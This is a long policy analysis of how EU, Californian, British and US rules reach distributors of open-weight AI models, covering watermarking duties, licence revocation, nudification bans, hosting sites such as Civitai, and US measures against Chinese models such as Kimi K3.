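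Refusing to sign the code had consequences for Meta. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take account of commitments that the provider made under a code. A signatory can also point to an agreed method of compliance, while Meta has to persuade the AI Office that its own method is good enough. Most of Meta's large American competitors signed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, along with Mistral AI, a French company that publishes some of its model weights.

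None of the main Chinese model developers has signed a separate voluntary code on marking AI-generated content, according to Huxiu, which counts about 190 signatories, this time including Meta. Huxiu suggests that signing could help the Chinese developers sell in Europe but might lead China to restrict the export of their weights. The legal duty to mark content applies to them whether or not they sign, so their absence is weak evidence of whether they intend to obey it.

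### Has any distributor declared that it will disobey?

It is unclear whether any distributor of open weights has publicly declared that it will disobey an AI-specific law. Meta and DeepSeek look most like refusers, but neither made such a declaration. Meta turned down a voluntary code, and DeepSeek disputed the scope of a privacy law. The developers who published no training summary come closer to non-compliance, but failing to publish one is different from announcing a refusal. Some may still have until 2027 to publish one, and others may have been slow or worried about copyright lawsuits.

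The Act gives developers who might refuse to comply little reason to make a declaration like GrapheneOS's. GrapheneOS promised its users that a feature they disliked would never appear on their phones. A missing training summary doesn't affect people who run the model, so a developer who objects to writing one can leave it unwritten. The volunteers most likely to publish a manifesto mostly fine-tune other people's models, and they seldom use enough compute to have duties under the Act. The companies subject to the full set of duties tend to have investors and European customers.

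Declaring a refusal would be less costly under the AI Act than under California's age-check law, where an intentional violation triples the maximum penalty, because Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for intentional and negligent infringements. But the Commission must consider the gravity of an infringement when it sets the fine, and a public refusal would mean it didn't have to prove intent.

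## Image generators: required watermarks, banned uses and the sites that host models

The EU's duties on model providers mostly concern documents and tests, which a developer can complete without changing the model. California and the EU also require AI image generators to mark their pictures as machine-made, which is the clearest example of a duty to build something into a model. A distributor could refuse this duty, as GrapheneOS refused to ask for users' ages, and even if the developer complies, anyone with the weights can remove the marking. From January 2027, California's law will therefore also bind the sites that host models. The EU has gone further and banned systems that make sexual images of children or of people who have not consented.

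### Marks added by code and marks trained into the weights

A provenance mark is a visible label or a hidden signal showing that AI made a piece of content. The simplest hidden mark is metadata, a record inside the image file that can name the generator and say when the image was made. C2PA, an industry standard for such records, adds a digital signature so that software can tell whether someone has altered the record. TechInformed points out that the signature does not stop anyone from removing the record. A watermark is a pattern of changes to the picture itself, too faint to see, that a detector program can recognise.

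The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) warned legislators that ordinary screenshots, file compression and photo editors can strip out watermarks. Watermarks can also mislead, because someone can pass a real photograph through a generator that only adds a watermark, then use the result to cast doubt on the photograph.

The source of the watermark matters even more for an open-weight model. In many generators, the weights produce an unmarked picture, and a separate program adds the watermark before saving the file. A company that runs a generator on its own servers controls that program, but people who download the weights choose their own. The 2022 release of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image model, included a script that watermarked its pictures. Other programmers soon wrote their own software for running the same weights, and they didn't have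 to include the watermarking step. A user could lose the watermark just by choosing a more convenient program, without meaning to deceive anyone.

Developers can instead train the mark into the weights. In 2023 Pierre Fernandez and colleagues at Meta demonstrated one method, Stable Signature. They retrained the last part of an image generator, which turns the model's internal representation into pixels, until it hid the same string of bits in every picture. Their detector could still recognise more than 90% of the pictures after cropping removed nine-tenths of each one, with fewer than one false alarm per million. A mark like this survives a change of software but may not survive further training, which can weaken it just as it can weaken a model's refusals. Most casual users would probably keep the mark, though, because removing it takes knowledge and effort.

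A watermark trained into a model's weights carries less information than metadata. Every copy of the weights hides the same bits in its images, which can identify the model but cannot record when a particular image was made. California's law requires the time and date, so a developer would still need a separate program to comply fully.

### California's AI Transparency Act

California passed its marking law, SB 942, in 2024. It covered anyone who produced a generative AI system that the public could access in the state and that had more than a million monthly visitors or users. The next year's amendment, *AB 853* (CalMatters, 2025), moved the start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for hosts and large online platforms. Eight weeks after the Act took effect, the state rewrote much of it through SB 1000, which became law on 30 September 2026 and applied at once (CalMatters,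 2026).

SB 1000 removed the million-user threshold. The Act now covers any person who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. A hobbyist who fine-tunes an image model and uploads the result may well fit that description. The same hobbyist would almost never use enough computing power to have duties under the EU's rules for model providers.

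A developer covered by the Act must put a hidden disclosure in every image, video or audio clip that the system creates or alters, except for minor changes such as cropping. Text is outside the requirement. The disclosure must give:

- the developer's name;
- the name and version of the system;
- the time and date;
- a unique identifier;
- whether the system created or altered the content.

The disclosure must also be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". The developer must provide a free tool that checks content for these disclosures, but SB 1000 lets it direct users to someone else's tool, which makes the law much easier for a small project to follow. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that developers no longer have to offer users a visible label as well.

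The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer who left an unmarked generator online for a year could owe about $1.8 million. Unlike California's age-check law, the Act does not raise the penalty for intentional violations, so announcing a refusal to comply would not by itself increase the fine.

The Act has no exemption for open source, although the same legislature voted in August to exempt open-source operating systems from age checks. The reason may be that exempting open image models would have excluded much of the software that worried legislators. In its analysis, the Assembly committee blamed open-source image models for making it cheap and easy to produce fake nude pictures of real people, including schoolchildren.

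Developers of open models may have a defence in the words "to the extent it is technically feasible", which now qualify the whole disclosure requirement. Adding a mark is feasible, but making it extraordinarily difficult to remove may not be once people have the weights. If a court accepted that argument, an open-source developer could comply by including an ordinary marking program. If the court rejected it, no developer could lawfully publish an image model in California, which would be an odd result for a law about labels. No court has yet decided the question.

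### Revoking a licence that cannot be revoked

The original Act also tried to control what happened to a model after its developer licensed it. According to Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*, the developer had to require licensees by contract to keep the system's ability to mark its output. If the developer learned that a licensee had removed that ability, the developer had 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

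A company that licenses its model to a few business customers could easily do this, but an open-source developer could not, because it has already given everyone permission to use and change the model. The Apache licence, which many open-weight models use, describes its copyright permission as perpetual and irrevocable. Slater (2026) explains in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that such permission is meant to let people build on software without worrying that its developer will later withdraw it.

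Suppose a developer releases an image model under the Apache licence and then learns that a company has published a fork that adds no watermarks. Under the original Act, the developer would have had four days to revoke the company's licence, which it had promised never to revoke. The company could argue that the revocation had no legal effect. Revocation also would not affect people who had already downloaded the fork, because they would have their own permission to use the original developer's parts of it. The developer could choose a different licence for its next version, but a licence that ended whenever somebody removed the watermark would not be open source as programmers normally understand the term.

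GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models, jointly asked legislators to fix this. They argued that revocation was unnecessary because the Act already applied directly to anyone who modified and deployed a system. They suggested requiring developers only to tell downstream users about good practice in a model's documentation, which they believed the EU's voluntary code on marking allowed.

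Some open-source advocates were unconvinced. Software Freedom Conservancy (2026), a charity that supports free software projects, drafted a letter for its supporters to send to state senators, accusing the companies of "purposely misunderstanding open source licensing" to oppose a law they disliked. The letter argued that none of the companies had released a complete generative AI system under an open-source licence, and noted that the GPL, a popular licence that requires modified versions to stay open, already provides for conflicts with other laws.

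The companies were right that the GPL clauses do not let the original developer revoke anyone's permission because of a missing watermark. The clauses forbid people to redistribute a program if another legal obligation stops them from following the licence. The charity was also right that an open licence does not protect a licensee from the law. A state can forbid a company to distribute an image generator that lacks a required watermark, even if the company has a valid copyright licence for it.

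SB 1000 settled the dispute mostly along those lines. A developer who licenses a system must tell the licensee about its duties under the Act. If the developer learns that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, the procedure is now as follows:

1. Within 72 hours, the developer either ends the licensee's permission or notifies the licensee of the problem.
2. A licensee who receives this notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and distributing it, including any copies, and to tell the developer which it has done.
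3. If the licensee does not report back, or reports that it has done neither, the developer reports it to California's attorney general.

Developers can send a notice instead of terminating the licence, which removes the conflict with irrevocable licences. They also have no duty to monitor licensees, so a developer who never hears about a fork need not act. The June version of the bill still required developers to terminate the licence, so the change came after the companies' campaign. The change closely resembles what the companies asked for, and they obtained it by lobbying, as the open-source developers who objected to California's age checks largely did.

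A developer with a principled objection could still refuse to send the notice or make the report. The reporting duty is more likely to cause conflict, because it requires an open-source developer to help the state pursue somebody for modifying software that the developer invited everyone to modify. But the attorney general could find the same fork on a public website without the developer's help. A pseudonymous modifier might also not be "identifiable", and then the developer would have nobody to report.

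### The duty on hosts from January 2027

From 1 January 2027, a host may not knowingly make available a generative AI system that does not place the required disclosures. AB 853 added this rule in 2025, when the disclosure requirement covered only developers of very popular systems, so the rule affected few hosted models. SB 1000 did not change the rule itself, but it removed the user threshold from the disclosure requirement, which extended the rule to image, video and audio models from developers of any size.

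The Act's definition of a host is missing a word, but it appears to cover any website or app from which Californians can download the source code or weights of a generative AI system. It sets no minimum size and applies even if downloads are free. Hugging Face and GitHub would qualify, and so might a university's mirror or a volunteer project's download page.

Hosts are liable only if they know about the problem, and it is not obvious how they would. The weights file usually doesn't show whether a model's images will carry a mark. A host could run the model and check its images, but if a separate program adds the mark, the weights alone will always seem to fail. It is also unclear whether the "system" that must place disclosures means only the weights or also the developer's recommended program. If it includes the program, a developer could satisfy the host by uploading a marking program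 that few people would use.

If a conscientious refuser published a manifesto promising never to mark its images, and somebody sent it to Hugging Face, the company could no longer plausibly deny knowing about the refusal. A developer who quietly left out the marking program could keep the model online until someone complained. Hosts might also ask everybody who uploads an image model to confirm that it complies, which would take little effort but would mostly exclude people who were honest about refusing.

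The threat to hosts may be smaller than it looks, because the provision that counts each day as a separate violation names developers, large online platforms and makers of recording devices, but not hosts. A court would have to decide whether a host that kept 1,000 unmarked models online owed $5,000 for one violation or $5 million for 1,000 violations. A cautious company would probably avoid that risk. It could delete the models everywhere, or block only Californian visitors and leave the models available to the rest of the world.

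### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that AI made or changed it. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as California's. Paul, Weiss (2026) reports that systems already on the market had until 2 December, which Mayer Brown (2026) notes was two months earlier than first proposed.

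In the California State Senate press release *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of a working group on the EU's voluntary marking code described the EU and California rules as aligned. The law actually took effect on August 2. Companies that operate in both places can probably use much of the same technology, but the differences are important for distributors of weights.

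| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who must mark the output | Anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state | The provider of a generative AI system on the EU market |
| Content covered | Images, video and audio | Images, video, audio and text |
| Information in the mark | Developer, system, version, time, identifier, and whether AI created or altered the content | That AI generated or altered the content |
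| Exemption for open source | None | None |
| Duty on hosts of unmarked models | Yes, from 1 January 2027, if they know | None in Article 50 |
| Maximum penalty | $5,000 per violation, counted daily for developers | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The AI Act generally exempts open-source AI systems, but expressly not from Article 50. Bare weights may still fall outside that article because, according to the Act's recitals, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A volunteer who uploads only weights may therefore have no marking duty in Europe, while a company that turns them into an app does. This puts the duty on someone who controls the finished software and usually has customers, but it does not address people who run the weights at home with software they choose themselves.

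The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes the voluntary code that GitHub and its allies referred to. Independent experts drafted the code, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). If GitHub's description is accurate, open-source developers can follow the code by giving advice in their documentation. Developers who object to building in a watermark might be willing to write a paragraph about one, so the code may give them very little to refuse.

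### How many generators marked their pictures

Before either law applied, most popular image generators did not mark their output adequately. *Missing the Mark*, later titled *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), worked out how the AI Act would apply to four ways of offering an image generator to the public, then checked what 50 widely used generators did in practice. It found adequate watermarking in 19 of them (38%) and adequate labelling of deepfakes in four (8%).

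These figures date from more than a year before the duties began, so they measure voluntary practice rather than compliance with the law. Watermarking may have become more common since. The study also covered well-known generators, and the thousands of modified models on hosting sites probably do worse, since many of their makers publish only weights. Still, 31 of the 50 generators lacked adequate watermarking, which developers can leave out without objecting to it on principle. A regulator trying to get more pictures marked might achieve more by persuading the developers of those 31 than by pursuing one outspoken objector.

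### Banned systems in the EU and Britain

On 2 December 2026 the EU began applying a ban on "nudification" systems. The new wording in Article 5 of the AI Act, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activities without that person's explicit consent. A companion provision covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for failing to mark images. The Act's open-source exemption does not apply here either.

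The EU ban on "nudification" apps may concern many distributors of weights because it extends beyond apps sold for undressing people in photographs. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), the agreement behind the law covered systems made for this purpose and systems placed on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. The provider of a general image generator can therefore break the law by releasing it without safeguards. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards.

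The law firm Paul, Weiss lists several other safeguards, including training a model to refuse, screening requests and reviewing the output. Screening and review normally depend on separate programs, which a user of open weights can leave out. Refusal training is part of the weights, but fine-tuning can weaken it. Developers can also keep sexual images out of the training data. Stability AI did this with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, but many users kept using the previous version they already had.

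An open-weight developer could argue that it had taken every reasonable measure that users could not remove after downloading the model. A regulator could reply that if users can remove every safeguard, releasing the weights was itself unreasonable. The regulator's view would turn a duty to build in safeguards into a duty to withhold the model. The Commission's guidelines may resolve this disagreement. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027.

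The ban also covers using such a system, but the AI Act's duties do not apply to individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Authorities can act against someone who makes these images at home only under criminal law, if at all.

Britain chose from the start to use criminal law to address child abuse images. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply an image generator made or adapted for creating such images. The maximum sentence was five years in prison. In November 2025 ministers proposed letting authorised developers and child-protection organisations test whether models could create these images, since testing could otherwise expose them to prosecution. It is unconfirmed whether the offence was in force by December 2026.

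Unlike any marking law or European recall, the possession offence would apply to the copies. Everybody in Britain who had the file would have to delete it, even if the developer could not be found or mirrors existed abroad, though police would still have to discover who had it. The offence is narrow and does not cover a general image model merely because somebody could misuse it. A government could write a similar offence for unmarked image generators, but it would then have to treat many people with harmless pictures and old software as criminals.

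Few distributors are likely to defend a model made for abuse as a matter of conscience. Civil disobedience, as Rawls describes it, appeals to a sense of justice that most people share, and that appeal would fail for such a model. Principled disputes will probably concern general-purpose models, whose developers can support the purpose of the ban and still object to a safeguard that would prevent them from publishing the weights.

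### Civitai and the pressure on hosting sites

Hosting sites are attractive targets for regulators because there are few of them and they can remove many models at once. They are also companies with staff and bank accounts, while the developers may be scattered and pseudonymous. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) examined how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, deal with harmful uploads. They argued that such sites could give regulators a point of access to AI development, provided that the sites had the resources to act carefully and fairly.

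Gorwa and Veale also explained why models are unusually difficult to moderate. A model is a tool with many uses, but in a sense it can also contain content. Someone can fine-tune an image model on photographs of one actress until it reliably reproduces her face. The resulting file contains no pictures, so a moderator has to judge it by its name, description and sample images, or run it to see what it makes.

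Civitai had many such files, mostly small add-ons that teach a large image model a particular style, character or person. In 2025 the Oxford researcher Will Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the models depicted women.

Payment companies forced Civitai to change before any AI law did. In April 2025 the site tightened its rules on extreme sexual content as its payment partners grew uneasy. In May its card processor dropped it anyway, unwilling to serve a site that allowed AI-generated sexual material. That month Civitai also banned all models and images of real people, sexual or not, citing both new laws and payment firms' demands. The processor's objection covered much lawful material, such as explicit drawings of invented adults. A regulator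 would have needed a statute to ban as much, and would have had to defend it in court.

Civitai next ran into difficulty in Britain, where the Online Safety Act requires sites that allow pornography to check users' ages and places other safety duties on sites where people share content. These rules apply to the service and don't dictate what a model must contain. Civitai said a team of its size could not afford to comply, and it blocked British visitors in July 2025, just before the age-check duty took effect. GrapheneOS had said it would accept losing markets on principle, but Civitai's decision was mainly about money. People in Britain could still reach the site with a VPN.

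The ban on models of real people removed them from the site that had made them easy to find, but users soon uploaded many of them to Hugging Face. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that more than 5,000 were there. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted, though the two figures come from different methods and users may have continued re-uploading models.

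The users chose Hugging Face, another large host, rather than BitTorrent or an anonymous server. Hugging Face is an American company with commercial customers, so it can be pressured in the same ways as Civitai, and California's law will apply to it from January 2027. The users' choice suggests that people who share models value a convenient, free and searchable site, and that they lose some of their audience with each removal. It also means that a rule enforced against only one host will mostly move the files to another.

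## American measures against Chinese open-weight models

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released an open-weight model called Kimi K3. American officials accused Moonshot of copying an American model and threatened it with sanctions. The government had little power over Moonshot, but it could regulate the many American companies already running Chinese models. By early December it had carried out none of its threats against Moonshot, and Americans could still lawfully download the company's models.

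No American authority had ordered Moonshot to do anything, so it was not a conscientious refuser. It was closer to VideoLAN, the French project that offers a DVD decryption library to anyone. In both cases, the users were the people an American court could most easily find.

### How export law treats published weights

American export controls apply to what leaves the country and to technology that people inside it share with foreigners. They do not restrict imports, so they do not cover someone in Ohio who downloads Kimi K3 from a Chinese server. Posting a copy publicly afterward legally counts as an export, but the exclusion for published material generally exempts the file.

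The Biden administration kept this exclusion when it first tried to control weights. In January 2025, its Framework for AI Diffusion created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that excluding models with public weights left most open-source development uncontrolled. A company that needed a licence to export its weights could therefore publish them without one.

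Controlling published weights might have achieved little. An analysis in Just Security argued that such controls would be easy to evade and could reduce American influence. It proposed judging each model's risk and choosing a suitable way to release it, instead of trying to keep public information from particular people.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. This did not affect published weights, because the general exclusion never depended on the framework. To control published weights, the Commerce Department would have to write an exception like the one for gun files. It could bind Americans who post or mirror weights, but it would not stop anyone in the United States from downloading Kimi K3 from China.

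### The order that Anthropic obeyed

The first export control that the United States actually applied to AI models covered two closed-weight models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the department cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

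The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that they were difficult to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. Even so, Anthropic had complied immediately, and it agreed to additional safeguards before the government lifted the controls.

Its legal basis for doing so was doubtful, as *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes. Customers of a hosted model never receive its weights, and the Commerce Department had advised since 2009 that a company selling remote computing power was providing a service rather than exporting technology.

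If the department had sent the same letter to the developer of a published model, the developer could have done little more than delete the download page. Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, used this difference in its marketing. The day after the order, it released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence and promised customers access without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the release a response to the order. Z.ai must already have trained the model by then, so the order can only have affected the release date and the marketing. But customers who had just lost Fable had good reason to want a model that nobody could switch off.

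### Kimi K3 and the distillation accusation

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and claimed world-class performance on several benchmarks, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Kimi K3 was then the world's largest open-weight model. American technology shares fell, as they had after DeepSeek's release the year before.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had acquired advanced Nvidia chips, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for distillation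 that amounts to theft, as quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The Entity List names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply with controlled technology.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and argued that distillation was common in both countries. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that K3 owed much of its success to talent, infrastructure and resources. In September three American security agencies found that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

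Even if Moonshot did distil Fable, that alone would not make it illegal for Americans to have the resulting weights. A US trade agency can block imports made with stolen trade secrets, but a federal appeals court held in 2015 that this power covers physical goods and not digital transmissions.

The accusation matters more for Moonshot's next model, which will need chips and perhaps more of Anthropic's output. The Commerce Department was already investigating whether Chinese developers had access to restricted chips. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) says Anthropic reported in October that new defences had cut the reasoning others could extract from its models by 90 to 99%. Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts. These measures may slow the development of new Chinese models, but they do not affect weights that are already public.

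### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

The threats alarmed American companies that build or depend on open-weight models. They responded with an open letter and a wider campaign against restrictions. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called models like Kimi "excellent" and urged the country to embrace them, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3*. Nvidia had a commercial interest because demand for its chips grows when more people run their own models.

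Anthropic stood to gain commercially from restrictions on open-weight models such as Kimi, which compete with the closed models it sells access to. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and described those without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), Amodei asked the government instead to control chip exports, prevent industrial-scale distillation and require safety testing of sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed.

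Testing would be much easier to require of an American developer than of Moonshot, whose models American laboratories could test only after release.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees with the campaign that banning open models would be "a terrible idea", but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. The campaign's strongest arguments, about competition and the freedom to adapt a model, support publishing weights, but they do not show that developers should be free to publish without testing first.

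### Threats, proposals and measures in force

The administration had repeatedly considered acting and then held back. In June, before K3 came out, an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration did not go ahead because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October it still had not listed anyone over distillation.

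In November officials were discussing a milder measure that would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they used Chinese models, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Officials wanted to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger American industry or Beijing.

Two days after that story, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on their seven-month investigation. Their 12 recommendations included barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairs also wanted an American programme to develop open-weight models. The recommendations have no legal force unless Congress or the administration adopts them.

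Some restrictions were already in force. The defence act for 2026 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. In June the government added Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, to a list of Chinese military companies that restricts Pentagon purchasing. On 24 November the Commerce Department put a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba on the Entity List over the suspected diversion of AI chips to China rather than over Qwen.

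| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it binds or would bind | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control on published weights | None in force | Americans who post or mirror the files | Downloads from foreign sites |
| Entity List | Zhipu listed; Moonshot threatened | Anyone supplying the developer with controlled technology | Use of published weights |
| Financial sanctions | Threatened | Americans who deal with the developer | Foreign hosts and existing copies |
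| Procurement bar | DeepSeek barred at the Pentagon; wider bars proposed | Government agencies and their contractors | Other companies and private users |
| Required disclosure | Under discussion | Companies that use Chinese models | The use itself |
| Ban on corporate hosting | None announced | American cloud companies and sites that host models | People who run the models on their own machines |
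| Penalty for downloading | Proposed in 2025; not enacted | Anyone in the United States | People abroad |

Zhipu's case suggests that an Entity List designation does not cut off American access to a developer's open-weight models, although Axios wrote that it effectively would without a licence. Zhipu is on the list, yet the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) complains in the chairs' joint report that the weights of Zhipu's latest model are publicly available. A listing restricts what Americans send to the developer, and someone who downloads a free file sends the developer no controlled technology. Cautious companies might still stop using the model, as some firms went further than the law required after the Tornado Cash sanctions.

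Financial sanctions would do more, because Hugging Face could not safely keep an account for a sanctioned developer, and a large company could not negotiate a commercial licence with it. But the main American sanctions statute does not let the President restrict trade in "informational materials", even with an enemy. In 2020 federal judges relied on this exemption to stop the first Trump administration from banning TikTok. Users of Kimi could argue that weights are informational materials too, though no court appears to have decided this.

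The government might ban corporate hosting under a different power, which lets the Commerce Department prohibit technology from foreign adversaries. In 2024 the department used it to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans or updating it. Unlike antivirus software, a downloaded model does not depend on updates, but a ban would still make K3 much harder to use because most people need a cloud company to run a model that large. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also favours focusing on the firms that provide access to models, and abandoning export controls that do not work.

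A penalty for downloading is the only measure in the table that would apply directly to private users. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on importing Chinese AI, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Like Britain's proposed possession offence, the ban could be enforced without finding the developer, but police would have difficulty detecting a model that runs offline.

China's government could order Moonshot to stop publishing weights, which could keep Americans from getting the next model more effectively than any measure in the table. In a speech on 17 July, the day after K3's release, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. According to the House chairs, Beijing has reportedly considered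 restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

### Are weights protected speech?

Any American law against publishing or downloading weights would face a free speech challenge. Moonshot would be a poor challenger, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. An American host or user could sue instead. In 1965 the Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. People in the United States therefore have some right to receive foreign speech, which could cover weights if they count as speech.

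The earlier rulings on code give the government two arguments. A challenger might fail the Third Circuit's test for gun files, because nobody writes weights for other people to read. Even if weights counted as speech, a court could uphold a restriction aimed at what the model can do, as in Corley.

Defenders of open weights can point out that researchers exchange them, as Bernstein and Junger did for encryption code. They can also argue that developers make deliberate choices about how a model answers, much as an editor does. Finally, people use models to write, and restricting a tool for producing speech can burden speech even if the tool is not itself expressive. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink newspapers used.

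The argument about tools seems the strongest, because it does not require a judge to find that the weights express a message. But it would not defeat every restriction. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, mainly because the app collected data on its American users. A model running on an American server need not send anything to China, so the government would have to cite other dangers, such as hacking or hidden faults in the code the model writes. A ban on government purchases would be the easiest restriction to defend, since a government has wide freedom to choose its own software, and a penalty for downloading would be the hardest.

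Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections anyway. The usual model is a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship, which also lies behind the objections to the encryption rules in Bernstein. Applied to weights, its principles would require roughly the following:

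- The law sets a definite standard, such as a measured ability to carry out cyberattacks, so that officials cannot refuse a licence because they dislike the developer.
- Officials decide within a short, fixed period.
- If they want to keep the weights private after that, they must go to court and prove the danger.
- The court rules quickly.

American export law exempts most licensing decisions from the usual judicial review, although people can still bring constitutional claims. The order to Anthropic shows how quickly officials can act under such a system and how little a company can do before it must comply.

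The argument for giving officials more freedom is that a release, unlike a delay, is permanent, which the Fifth Circuit accepted in the case over the gun files. Tests for dangerous abilities may also take longer than a film censor's review, and some of the evidence may be secret. But a developer can lose most of a model's value during a delay of several months, because newer models soon overtake it. A court could allow a brief temporary order while it considers the evidence, which would protect the government without letting officials delay a release indefinitely.

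Even a carefully designed scheme would mostly restrict American developers. Reflection AI, an American startup that released an open-weight model called Beam in October, would have to apply for a licence, while Moonshot could publish from Beijing without one. The scheme could therefore hold back the American alternatives the House chairs want.

### What a ban on business use could change

American companies use Chinese models enough that a ban on business use would matter. The chairs found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to many models, the Chinese share rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models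 in 2026. Both figures are limited, because many downloaders never use a model seriously and large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic do not appear in OpenRouter's data.

Airbnb runs customised Qwen models through American service providers. One model powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or held a commercial agreement with one, so sanctions that only stopped payments would have changed little for them.

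A direct ban on using the models would be different, because both companies have a lot to lose and could hardly hide such large systems. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though replacing one built into a larger system might take up to six months. With a reasonable transition period, most large companies would probably comply, even without any cooperation from Moonshot or Alibaba. How much they would lose by switching would depend on the alternatives. In the ranking that the committees used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

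Enforcement would be harder where companies have modified a model. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original. SpaceX, a major military contractor, has since bought Anysphere. A proposed section of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 tries to cover modified models by restricting "derivative models", including those made by fine-tuning or distilling a restricted one. If the section became law, the Pentagon could not use Composer 2, even though an American company made and sells it.

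The Pentagon would first need to know what Composer 2 was built on. The chairs therefore also recommended a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product. These would make American businesses responsible for keeping the records, which they can do even if the original developer publishes nothing about its training data.

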